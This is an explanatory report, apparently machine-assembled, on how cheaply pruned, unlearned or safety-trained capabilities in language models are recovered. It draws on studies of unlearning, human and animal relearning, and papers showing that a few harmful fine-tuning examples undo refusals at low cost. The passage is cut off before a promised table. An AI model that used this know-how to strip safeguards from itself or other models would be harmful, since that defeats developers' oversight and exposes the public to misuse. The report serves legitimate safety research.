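# How cheaply a model relearns a capability that was pruned, unlearned or trained away

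## What does it mean to remove a capability, and how is the cost of relearning it measured?

Capability removal means making an AI model unable, or at least unwilling, to do a particular thing, such as help a novice with a biological weapon or write software that breaks into other computers. Developers have several ways of doing this, and further training can undo all of them to some degree. The recovery cost of a removal is the amount of training needed to bring the capability back to a stated level, measured in examples, computing time or money.

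A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, consists of numbers called weights or parameters and a fixed procedure for combining them with a text to predict the next token. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that make up the text. Large models have billions of weights. Training starts with random weights. A program gives the model a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted each token (the loss), calculates a small change to each weight that would lower the loss, and makes all the changes at once, which completes one step. The first and longest round of training, pretraining, can take hundreds of thousands of steps. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, using far fewer examples.

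An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and train it further. The developer can release a safer version later but cannot recall the copies, and any filter that screened requests on the developer's servers does not apply to them. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, accept that no change to the weights can make recovery impossible, because someone with enough computing power can always train a model from scratch. A developer can only make recovery require a lot of computing power, and must do so without badly damaging related useful skills.

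### Four kinds of removal

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The developer fine-tunes it on examples of such requests paired with refusals, or on human judgements of which of two replies is better, until it declines most harmful requests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe refusal training as the primary safeguard against malicious use. Strictly speaking, it doesn't remove a capability, because the knowledge needed to answer stays in the weights, and a cleverly worded prompt can sometimes draw it out without any retraining.

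Unlearning changes the weights of a trained model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge or a skill. The developer needs a forget set, the material the model should lose, and usually a retain set, the material it should keep. *SoK*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines the goal by comparison with an ideal model, retrained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Unlearning then means minimizing the distance D(p_u, p*) between the unlearned model's outputs, p_u, and the ideal model's outputs, p*. Because this definition concerns outputs, and two models with very different weights can produce the same outputs, Ren and colleagues sort the methods by intention. Gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step to raise the loss on the forget set, is meant to erase the knowledge. Other methods are meant to keep the knowledge out of the model's answers, even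 if it remains in the weights. The survey adds that, on recent evidence, many methods meant to erase knowledge may in practice only suppress it.

Pruning deletes weights, neurons or larger parts of the network by setting them to zero or cutting them out. Engineers often prune a model to make it smaller and faster. To remove a capability, they have to find parts that matter for the forget set and little else, and such parts may not exist. Proud and Fram tried four ways of locating the relevant weights or features, and none clearly beat untargeted or random edits. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach, in which the developer confines what the model learns about a hazardous subject to a small set of parameters during training, then deletes those parameters before release.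 One training run can then yield a complete model for trusted users and a pruned one for everyone else.

With data filtering, the developer leaves material on a subject out of the pretraining data, so the model never learns it. Teaching the model that subject later is therefore first-time learning, not relearning. Changing the filter requires a new pretraining run. Maiwald and colleagues withheld viral proteins from models trained to predict hidden parts of protein sequences. Their narrowest filter, for virus families that infect humans, removed 0.11% of the sequences. Their widest, for all viral proteins and close relatives, removed 4.8%.

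### WMDP and RMU

Much of the research on unlearning hazardous knowledge uses a test and a method from Li and colleagues. The test, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), has 3,668 public multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. A public list of truly dangerous facts would itself be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge that precedes, borders on or is a component of hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

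RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, is the method they built to bring the score down. As a text passes through a model, each layer turns it into a new set of numbers, the activations, which the next layer takes as its input. RMU fine-tunes the model on a loss with two parts, measured at one chosen layer:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

The forget part is the squared distance between the model's activations on hazardous text and a fixed random vector, scaled up by a constant. Lowering it pushes the activations towards a large, meaningless target, which leaves the later layers with little usable information. The retain part is the squared distance between the new activations and the original model's activations on harmless text. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles for this text. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

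On Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, RMU lowered the WMDP biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the computer security score from 44.0% to 28.2%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but performance on its virology and computer security questions fell steeply. Li and colleagues also ran an automatic search for prompts that would extract a forbidden answer from a larger model, Yi-34B. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. The search used only one biology question and one computer security question, and it did not change the model's weights.

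RMU may not have removed the knowledge, since a low score in one question format is weak evidence of forgetting. It had altered only three layers, and Li and colleagues conceded that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Proud and Fram later applied RMU to geography facts in two newer models. With their deepest edits, the models' accuracy at ranking possible completions fell to between 47% and 60%. But when they put each candidate answer to the same models as a yes-or-no question, the true answer ranked first every time. These edits also damaged other abilities more than Proud and Fram were willing to allow.

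### Savings and the never-trained reference

Psychologists have long had a way round this problem. A person who cannot recall a list of syllables may still keep some trace of it, and the trace shows up as faster learning the second time. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied his own memory in the 1880s, expressed the gain as a proportion, the savings:

savings = (effort the first time − effort the second time) / effort the first time

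Someone who needs 20 trials to learn a list and 13 to relearn it weeks later has saved 7 of the 20 trials, or 35%. Savings of zero mean that relearning took as many trials as learning the list the first time.

The formula works badly for models if "the first time" means the original training, because the model may have known nothing at all when that training began. Suppose a model needed 1,000 steps to reach a certain score on a chemistry test, and after unlearning it gets back there in 100 steps of fine-tuning. The savings are 90%, but the unlearning may still have worked. The model could already handle English and knew a good deal of related chemistry when fine-tuning began, so it might have learned the missing part quickly even if it had never seen it before.

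In a second comparison, the researcher gives the same fine-tuning to a never-trained reference, an otherwise equal model whose training data left out the forget set. If the reference reaches the score in 120 steps, the unlearned model is only 20 steps ahead, and general knowledge accounts for nearly all of its speed. If the reference needs 800 steps, the lead is 700 steps and, barring chance differences between training runs, has to come from something the unlearning left in the weights. Measured against the reference's effort instead of the first-time effort, the savings are about 17% in the first case and 87.5% in the second.

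*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) treats forgetting as concerning only the information that the weights hold about the deleted data beyond what the remaining data would have supplied. For example, anyone can guess that the people in a deleted set of photographs had two eyes, without having seen the photographs or the model. A model that has properly forgotten something may therefore still answer some questions about it correctly. When Golatkar and colleagues retrained a network without 100 photographs of one celebrity, but with other photographs of the same person, it misclassified only 15.3% of the omitted photographs.

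The reference model is expensive because it needs its own training run. Data filtering produces one as a by-product, and Maiwald and colleagues trained both filtered and unfiltered versions of the same models. But cost limited them to one run for each combination of model size and filter.

### Relearn time as a test of unlearning

Unlearning research began with privacy, and its early experiments used small image classifiers. Golatkar and colleagues wanted these networks to forget either a whole class, such as one celebrity's face, or a hundred images from a class. They compared their own method, which adds noise to the weights, with simpler ones. Some of the simpler methods did well by error rate. After gradient ascent on one celebrity's photographs, a network got all of them wrong and matched the error on ordinary test images of a network that had never seen them. They then trained each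 network on the forgotten images again and measured its "re-learn time", the number of epochs (full passes through the data) until the loss reached a fixed threshold. Networks treated with any of the simpler methods quickly returned to perfect performance. Those treated with noise took longer, closer to the time of the network that had never seen the images, but the noise also made them somewhat less accurate on the images they were supposed to keep.

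*Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020), from the same group, also used relearn time as a proxy for the information left in the weights. The Anamnesis Index, from *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* by Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), divides the unlearned model's relearn time by that of a reference model trained without the forget set. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a value near 1 indicates effective unlearning, and a value far below 1 means that information is left. In the chemistry example, the index would be 0.83 with the fast reference and 0.125 with the slow one. Subtracting the index from 1 gives the savings relative to the reference.

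The survey also describes a weakness of relearn time that Chundawat and colleagues noticed. An unlearned model can regain much of its accuracy very quickly but take a long time to regain the rest, if it ever does. The time to full recovery may then look reassuringly long, even though most of the capability returned almost at once. The amount of training needed for recovery therefore means little unless the level of recovery is also given. Researchers can instead fix the amount of training and measure how much of the capability returns. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) does this with a "relearning probe", which trains a copy of the unlearned model on the forget set for five epochs. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for reporting relearning time in seconds, which gives little information about how the learning proceeds,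 and proposes measuring how slowly the model converges on the forgotten data.

The measured amount of retraining also depends on when and how the model is tested. Maiwald and colleagues count a capability as recovered when the filtered model matches the unfiltered one. Because they mostly tested every 500 steps, they report how much retraining this took as an interval between two tests. Proud and Fram found that part of the recovery can disappear when a model is converted from the 32-bit numbers used in training to the 16-bit numbers usually used to run it, because rounding erases very small changes. In their gentlest relearning runs on a programming skill, 82% of the measured gain disappeared. Stronger runs kept almost all of it, so rounding does not protect against relearning, but a study that tests only one of the two versions can misstate how much retraining is needed.

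### Units of cost

Studies report recovery cost in several units, and each leaves something out.

| Unit | What it counts | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Items in the fine-tuning set | Their length, the number of passes over them, the difficulty of finding them |
| Steps | Updates of the weights | The amount of text behind each update |
| Tokens | Text processed, repeats included | The size of the model |
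| Operations | Arithmetic performed | The speed of the hardware and how fully the software uses it |
| Chip-hours | Time on a given processor | The differences between processors |
| Dollars | Rent for the processors | Changes in price, labour, failed attempts, the cost of data |

Step counts are the easiest measure to misread, because the number of tokens in a step can vary. In the protein experiments, a pretraining step covered about 2.1 million tokens and a fine-tuning step about 262,000, so 5,000 fine-tuning steps processed only as many tokens as 625 pretraining steps. Tokens are a better basis for comparison within one model, but the computation per token rises with model size. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that their 3-billion-parameter model needs 4.1 times as much arithmetic per token as their 650-million-parameter model.

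The usual estimate of the arithmetic in training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two for the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to compute the update. Fine-tuning a hypothetical model with 1 billion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes 6 × 10⁹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second, but training runs don't reach that peak. Maiwald and colleagues assume 34% of it, which is cautious compared with the 38 to 43% that the developers of the Llama 3 models reported. At 34%, the chip performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and finishes in roughly 1,800 seconds, or half an hour. If the chip rents for 4 dollars an hour, the job costs about 2 dollars. With ten times the parameters or ten times the tokens, it would cost about 20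 dollars.

Those 2 dollars pay for one successful run by someone who already has the right text. Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of finding and preparing data out of their own estimates. They think this is reasonable for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public, but caution that it may not be for other kinds of models and data.

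## How much faster do people and animals relearn what they have forgotten?

In 1879 and 1880 Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized more than 1,200 lists of nonsense syllables and later relearned every one, as he describes in his 1885 book *Memory*. In a typical session he studied eight lists of 13 syllables, each until he could recite it twice without a mistake. Between 20 minutes and 31 days later, he relearned the lists to the same standard. He calculated his savings by comparing how long the two rounds took.

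He saved 58% after 20 minutes, 44% after an hour and 34% after a day. From then on the loss was slow, and after 31 days he still saved 21%. A short formula fitted his results fairly well:

savings (in %) = 184 / ((log t)^1.25 + 1.84)

Here t is the delay in minutes and the logarithm has base 10. The formula gives savings of 30% after one day and 21% after 31 days. Ebbinghaus never tested a delay of a year, but if the formula held that long, savings would still be about 17%. He expected the effect to vanish only after "an indefinitely long period of time", but he called the formula no more than shorthand for one person's results.

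Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with Joeri Dros, then aged 22, as the only subject. He spent about 70 hours over 75 days learning and relearning 69 sets of eight lists. Before that, he practised on 33 other sets so that a general improvement at learning syllables would not count as savings. The table compares the savings of Ebbinghaus and Dros with those of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of an earlier German replication.

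| Delay | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58.2% | 54.4% | 44.2% | 47.2% |
| 1 hour | 44.2% | 43.2% | 32.5% | 37.3% |
| 9 hours | 35.8% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 27.6% |
| 1 day | 33.7% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 31.7% |
| 2 days | 27.8% | 36.5% | 28.6% | 23.0% |
| 6 days | 25.4% | 30.9% | 20.5% | 16.8% |
| 31 days | 21.1% | 25.8% | 20.1% | 4.1% |

The four people's results agree closely for the first day. Savings stop falling for a while, and in two of the four people they rise between nine hours and one day. Ebbinghaus had noticed how little he forgot in that interval and attributed it to chance, because he didn't think even a night's sleep could explain it. Murre and Dros compared all four curves and think the jump is probably real.

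Dros's result at 31 days differs from the other three, partly because of how savings were measured. He saved 4.1% of the repetitions but 9% of the time. He was also getting slower at learning new lists, by about 2.7 seconds per set per day, so he was learning more slowly in general when he relearned the 31-day lists. Correcting for this raises the savings to about 14%, still well below the other three. It would have been better to compare his relearning with a new list learned the same day than with his first learning a month earlier.

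Psychologists later largely abandoned savings because they found it less reliable than other measures of memory. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, defend it with a mathematical proof that savings does not depend on how strongly a person initially learned the material. However, the method fails for very easy material. Someone who masters a list in one reading, forgets it within ten minutes and masters it again in one reading the next day has savings of zero, however strong the remaining memory trace, because relearning can't take less than one reading. Murre and Dros describe this imaginary learner as having perfect savings, but their own definition gives zero.

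### Savings without recall or recognition

Ebbinghaus relearned each list without first testing how much of it he could still recite. After an hour he presumably remembered some of it, so part of his savings came from material he had not forgotten. In the 1970s Thomas Nelson, a psychologist at the University of Washington, devised a way to study only what people had forgotten.

*A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) describes his method. A participant learns about 20 pairs, each a two-digit number with a noun, and returns weeks later. The experimenter shows each number, asks for the noun and sets aside the pairs the participant misses. The experimenter then puts some of these back on the list unchanged and shuffles the numbers and nouns of the rest into new pairs. The participant studies the whole list once more. The new pairs serve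 as a never-trained reference because their numbers and nouns are as familiar as those of the old pairs, and only the link between them is new.

Nelson reported savings in 1971 for pairs that people could not recall, and in 1978 for pairs that they could not recognise either. Groninger and Groninger suspected that his design put recognition at a disadvantage, because his participants had learned the pairs through recall tests, so they trained 35 students with recognition tests instead. Two to four weeks later, the students recalled fewer than 20% of the pairs. Among the pairs that they could not recognise either, they correctly recalled 38.3% of the old pairs after one study trial, compared with 25.3% of the shuffled ones. The gap was much wider for pairs that they had recognised but not recalled, at 60.0% against 27.3%.

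The advantage of 13 percentage points is modest, and it shrank to 7 points when the students had unlimited time to answer. The recognition test was also demanding. The students had to match 20 numbers with 20 nouns on one sheet, so they could miss a pair that they would have recognized on an easier test. The experiment therefore shows that people can retain memories that a reasonable test doesn't detect, but a better test might have detected them without any relearning.

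MacLeod (1976), in *Bilingual Episodic Memory*, tested what kind of information survives forgetting. Twenty-three students of French learned a list of pairs, each containing an English or French noun, and five weeks later they could recall about 36% of them. They then studied a new list once. They learned 70% of the pairs in which a forgotten word was unchanged, and 59% of those in which its translation replaced it, such as "horse" for "cheval". When an unrelated word replaced it, they learned 34% if the new word was in the original language and 41% if it was in the other. Memory for a word's meaning had evidently lasted longer than memory for its language.

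The surviving trace helped people learn some words related to the forgotten one, but not others. In earlier studies that MacLeod reviews, someone who had forgotten "car" found it easier to learn "vehicle" or "Buick" in its place, but gained no reliable benefit with the synonym "auto". MacLeod also found some savings when participants still could not produce the original word after relearning, but the effect was much weaker, so most of the benefit accompanied the return of the old memory.

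MacLeod extended the work to pictures in *Forgotten but Not Gone* (1988). His later review, *The Six R's of Remembering*, reports that people showed savings for words, line drawings and photographs, even when they had failed to recognise them before relearning. But the savings appeared only when the final test measured recall, not recognition, which suggested to MacLeod that relearning might help people retrieve a memory as well as store it. Groninger and Groninger, however, found an advantage on their final recognition test, 46.0% against 33.7%. It is therefore unclear how general the effect is, and researchers can miss savings if they choose the wrong final test.

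### Savings after years or decades

A few researchers have tested much longer delays, usually on themselves or their families. In *Two case studies of very long-term retention*, Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021) tested a co-author, Richard Atkinson, on sequences of adjectives he had memorised for his doctoral research in 1954. They put half of the words in the original order and scrambled the rest. Over 15 passes through the lists, Atkinson anticipated an average of 2.9 words correctly in the original order and 1.6 in the scrambled order. He didn't realise the words came from his dissertation. With one person and two sessions, the difference could be chance, and Maxcey and colleagues call it only suggestive.

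Their other case is better supported because it includes many hours of measurement. Denis Cousineau spent 74 one-hour sessions in 1998 and 1999 searching for certain shapes on a screen. When he resumed after 22 years, he was about as fast in his first session as he had been in the twelfth of the original sessions. With unfamiliar shapes of the same design, he had to learn the search again, although he was faster than he had been as a beginner. Some of his advantage therefore came from general practice at the task, and the rest was specific to the old shapes. He had occasionally seen those shapes while preparing publications but had not practised the search.

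Savings can also fade with time. Harold Burtt, an American psychologist, read passages of Sophocles in the original Greek to his son, who knew no Greek, every day from the age of 15 months to three years. *An Experimental Study of Early Childhood Memory* (1941), Burtt's final report, compares how many repetitions the boy later needed to memorise some of those passages and similar new ones. At eight and a half, he needed an average of 317 for the old passages and 435 for the new ones, a saving of 27%. The saving fell to 8% at 14 and was practically gone by 18. This was one child who had only listened to the passages, without having to memorise them, so his rate of forgetting may not apply to well-practised material.

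People can retain traces of a childhood language they no longer remember. In *Preserved Implicit Knowledge of a Forgotten Childhood Language*, Bowers, Mattys and Gage (2009) trained English speakers who had heard Hindi or Zulu as children but remembered none of it. Those under 40 learned to tell apart difficult Hindi or Zulu sounds they had once known. Those over 40 did not, and neither did young people with no childhood exposure. The sample was very small, so the apparent limit at 40 is uncertain.

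Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2017), in *Early Phonology Revealed by International Adoptees' Birth Language Retention*, recruited 29 Dutch adults who had been adopted from Korea and had no conscious knowledge of Korean, and 29 similar adults without that history. Both groups practised telling apart three kinds of Korean consonant that Dutch lacks. The adoptees learned faster and applied the distinction to consonants they had not practised. Those who had left Korea at three to five months old did as well as those who had left at 17 months or later. Traces of the sound system evidently survive for decades, even from before a child speaks. But the study tested only sounds, so the adoptees may have no head start with Korean words or grammar.

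It is hard to rule out that people have had contact with the old material in the meantime, and even short reminders can affect relearning. Campbell and Jaynes (1969), in *Effect of Duration of Reinstatement on Retention of A Visual Discrimination*, taught 160 young rats to distinguish light from dark. For the next ten weeks, some rats received a weekly reminder lasting 7.5 to 60 minutes, and others received none. The longer the reminders, the better the rats did when they relearned the task. An adult who has occasionally heard a childhood language in films or on visits may owe some of the savings to that exposure.

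### Extinction and rapid reacquisition

An animal can also stop responding because the response no longer has a purpose. A rabbit that hears a tone just before a mild shock near its eye, many times over, learns to close its inner eyelid at the tone alone. If the experimenter then keeps playing the tone without the shock, the response fades, which psychologists call extinction. After a rest, the response often partly returns without further training, an effect called spontaneous recovery that Ivan Pavlov described in dogs.

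Napier, Macrae and Kehoe (1992), in *Rapid Reacquisition in Conditioning of the Rabbit's Nictitating Membrane Response*, paired the tone with the shock again after extinction. The rabbits recovered the response much faster than they had first learned it, even after extended extinction training. The result is awkward for the best-known mathematical account of conditioning, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. For a single signal, it describes the change on each trial as

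change in V = r × (λ − V)

V is the strength of the link between tone and shock, r is a learning rate, and λ is the highest strength the shock can support. Without the shock, λ is zero and V falls towards zero. With r = 0.1 and λ = 1, an animal needs 16 trials to raise V from zero to 0.8. If extinction has returned V to zero, it needs 16 trials again. Even if extinction stops early and leaves V at 0.1, the animal saves only one trial. If an animal relearns much faster than this, it must have kept something other than V.

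Mark Bouton of the University of Vermont argues that extinction leaves most of the original learning in place. A rat that has learned to fear a tone also learns that the tone is now harmless, and its surroundings help determine which lesson it follows. This explains why a rat that has stopped fearing a tone in one cage often fears it again in another.

Relearning after extinction is sometimes slow. In *Slow Reacquisition Following the Extinction of Conditioned Suppression* (1986), Bouton gave rats a tone followed by a foot shock, and measured their fear by how much the tone reduced their lever pressing for food. After prolonged extinction, in which the tone came without the shock, pairing the two again restored the fear slowly. In such experiments, relearning can even take longer than first learning with an unfamiliar signal, so the savings are negative. Bouton and Swartzentruber (1989),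 in *Slow Reacquisition Following Extinction*, linked the delay to the place where extinction had happened, which kept reminding the rats that the tone was safe.

After many pairings of a signal with an outcome, an animal may have learned that one pairing usually means more will follow, so the first new pairing after extinction brings the old behaviour back. Bouton, Woods and Pineño (2004) tested this idea in *Occasional Reinforced Trials during Extinction Can Slow the Rate of Rapid Reacquisition* by mixing a few food rewards into the extinction phase, so that a rewarded trial no longer reliably predicted another. Rats given these occasional rewards relearned more slowly than rats that received no food during extinction. The speed of relearning therefore depends on what the animal learned during extinction as well as on how much of the original learning remained.

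### Savings in reaching movements

In a common experiment on relearning movements, a person reaches for a target without seeing their hand, guided by a cursor on a screen. The computer then rotates the cursor's path by, say, 30 degrees. The person misses at first, but within a few dozen attempts aims far enough to the other side to hit the target. When the computer removes the rotation, the person gradually returns to normal reaching. If the rotation comes back later, most people correct for it faster than they did the first time.

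Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, proposed that motor learning involves two processes, one that learns and forgets quickly and one that does both slowly. After a short return to normal conditions, the slow process might still correct for the earlier rotation by 10 degrees while the fast one corrects by 10 degrees in the opposite direction. The person then reaches straight, although part of the earlier learning is intact. When the rotation returns, the person relearns faster because the slow process is already correcting for it. Zarahn and colleagues (2008), in *Explaining Savings for Visuomotor Adaptation*, found that this could not fully explain the effect, because people still relearned faster after enough normal reaching to return both processes to zero.

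Herzfeld and colleagues (2014), in *A Memory of Errors in Sensorimotor Learning*, suggested that the brain remembers errors and corrects more strongly when it meets a familiar one. Other researchers think people remember a strategy, such as aiming to the left of the target. Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer (2015) tested this in *The Influence of Movement Preparation Time on the Expression of Visuomotor Learning and Savings* by giving people too little time to work out where to aim, and the savings disappeared. In *Savings upon Re-Aiming in Visuomotor Adaptation* (2015), Morehead and colleagues asked people where they were aiming and found the savings in the reported aim.

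Avraham and colleagues (2021) found in *Reexposure to a Sensorimotor Perturbation Produces Opposite Effects on Explicit and Implicit Learning Processes* that the automatic part of the adjustment, which people can't control at will, was weaker the second time. A remembered strategy therefore seems to account for much of the savings with rotated cursors. This may not be true of skills that people practise for years, because automatic habits have more time to form.

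### Physical traces of forgotten learning

Some of what remains after forgetting is visible under a microscope. Most excitatory connections between neurons in the cortex sit on dendritic spines, tiny outgrowths of the receiving cell. In *Experience Leaves a Lasting Structural Trace in Cortical Circuits*, Hofer and colleagues (2009) closed one eye of adult mice for several days and watched spines in the visual cortex. As the cortex shifted towards responding to the open eye, certain neurons formed new spines at twice the usual rate. After the closed eye was reopened, the cortex returned to its normal balance between the eyes, but many of the new spines stayed. When the researchers closed the same eye again, the cortex shifted faster than before, and spine formation did not increase again.

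The leftover spines are a plausible cause of the faster second shift, since the cortex did not have to build them again. But Hofer and colleagues did not remove the spines to test whether the second shift would still be faster without them. The experiment also concerned adjustment to altered vision, which may work differently from memory for facts or events.

In the sea slug *Aplysia*, a memory came back after the connections that seemed to store it had gone. A series of shocks to the tail makes the slug overreact to touch for days. In *Reinstatement of Long-Term Memory Following Erasure of Its Behavioral and Synaptic Expression in Aplysia*, Chen and colleagues (2014) abolished this reaction with drugs, then restored it with a brief course of shocks that was too weak to create a lasting memory in untrained slugs. In separate experiments on neurons in a dish, they imitated the training with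 serotonin, a chemical messenger, which made the cells grow new contact points. The drugs reduced the number of contact points to its original level, but the cells lost some that had been there before the serotonin as well as some of the new ones.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the memory can't be stored in stable connections. The slugs' behaviour does show that some trace of the memory survived the drugs, much as savings show that a trace remains in a person. The location of that trace is less clear, because the researchers counted connections in cultured cells but tested memory in whole animals. Some altered connections elsewhere in the slug's nervous system could have survived.

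Ryan and colleagues (2015), in *Engram Cells Retain Memory under Retrograde Amnesia*, retrieved a forgotten memory in mice without retraining them. They gave the mice a shock in a particular chamber and made the neurons active at the time, called engram cells and thought to hold the memory, sensitive to light. They then injected a drug that blocks protein production, which kept the memory from stabilizing. The next day the mice showed little fear in the chamber, and their engram cells lacked the extra spines and stronger connections seen in mice with normal memory. But when the researchers activated those cells with light, the mice froze in fear.

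Ryan and colleagues propose that the memory is stored in which cells connect to which, and that strong connections are needed mainly to retrieve it. Their mice had been amnesic for one day, because of a drug, so the result doesn't establish that ordinary forgetting over months or years preserves this pattern. They also didn't measure how much training the mice would have needed to regain the fear without the light.

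## How little fine-tuning undoes safety training?

Ten examples can be enough to undo much of a model's safety training, and the computing time can cost less than a dollar. Safety training is easier to reverse than pruning or unlearning because it leaves most of the original learning in place, as happens when a conditioned response is extinguished in an animal. Fine-tuning only has to change how the model responds, and a change learned on a few requests carries over to many others.

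### The first measurements

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then gave each model 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of replies that got the worst grade.

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned a model ten times as large. They counted how many of 783 harmful requests the model refused, and withheld their training data and exact methods to prevent misuse.

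| Model | Examples | Cost | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | under $0.20 | 1.8% harmful | 88.8% harmful |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | not given | 1.8% harmful | 91.8% harmful |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 | 5 steps | 0.3% harmful | 50.0% harmful |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 | 50 steps | 0.3% harmful | 80.0% harmful |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | withheld | under $200 | 95% refused | 0.6% refused |

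The two measures are not interchangeable, because a reply that isn't a refusal can still be vague or wrong. A refusal rate of 0.6% therefore doesn't mean that 99.4% of the answers were harmful. The $200 covered both generating the training examples and renting one processor, while the 20 cents was only OpenAI's charge for the training.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is also not an open-weight model. OpenAI trained it on its own computers with examples that the researchers uploaded, so the company could have inspected them. OpenAI's filter flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. A stricter filter might have caught them, since GPT-4 gave every one the worst grade. But anyone can fine-tune published weights without passing a filter.

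*Badllama 3* (2024) reports that removing safety training took hundreds of processor-hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024, thanks to better algorithms. With standard methods, it cost under 50 cents for Llama 3 8B and under $2.50 for Llama 3 70B. The result can be a file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone can add to their own copy of the model, so once one person has paid for the fine-tuning, others can remove the safety training for almost nothing.

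Undoing safety training does not obviously take more fine-tuning in newer models. When Proud and Fram fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B that they had taught to refuse, refusals had fallen to 20% or less by eight steps, the first point they measured.

### Why a few steps are enough

Safety training seems to work mostly on the opening words of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) observed that refusals are formulaic. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat harmful requests, it began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

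The base version of the model, which had gone through pretraining but no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Forcing its answers to start with a refusal phrase cut the figure to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by making such openings more likely, without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

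To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues ran the base and safety-trained models over the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at every position. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the probability the safety-trained model gives to v as the next token, q(v) is the probability the base model gives it, and the sum is over all possible tokens. D is zero where the two models give the same probabilities. In both the Llama models and Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, D was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

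The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose safety training cuts the probability of the opening from 0.5 to 0.001 but doesn't change the probability of the rest. The full answer becomes 500 times less likely, and the model looks safe in ordinary tests. Fine-tuning then only has to make the opening likely again to undo the safety training.

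Qi and colleagues trace this to how developers train models. People who write example refusals don't normally begin with half of a harmful answer. When developers instead reward or penalize the model's own replies, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it isn't trained to recover from one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical reason. The base model already continues a refusal well once it has begun, so the later tokens change the weights little. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise argues that the training signal is strongest for early tokens.

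Fine-tuning on harmful examples reverses safety training. The safety-trained model assigns very low probability to the opening words of a compliant answer, so the loss on those words is high and the first updates are large. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the beginning of the answer.

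When fine-tuning strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens of an answer and only weakly discouraged changes to later ones, the rate of harmful answers was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. This is better evidence than the divergence measurements, because it shows that protecting the opening preserves the refusals. The method is of little use for open-weight models, since whoever retrains the model would have to choose to use it, but a company that fine-tunes models for its customers could impose it.

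Safety training's focus on the opening of an answer only partly explains why so little fine-tuning undoes it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further to break off a harmful answer and refuse. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases and the new one in 2.8%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the new safety training, although less completely in several of their tests. Training a model to refuse partway through an answer leaves its harmful knowledge intact, and a few more updates can expose it.

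Most of the direct evidence comes from small Llama 2 and Gemma models, and safety training does not have to be so shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of the training material made the suppression of unsafe text 2.7 times as strong, on a logarithmic scale, between the 20th and 100th tokens. But *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

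### Losing refusals by accident

People can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 by fine-tuning chat models on ordinary, harmless material. In 2024, Qi and colleagues repeated the experiment with narrower tasks and a second open-weight model. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully.

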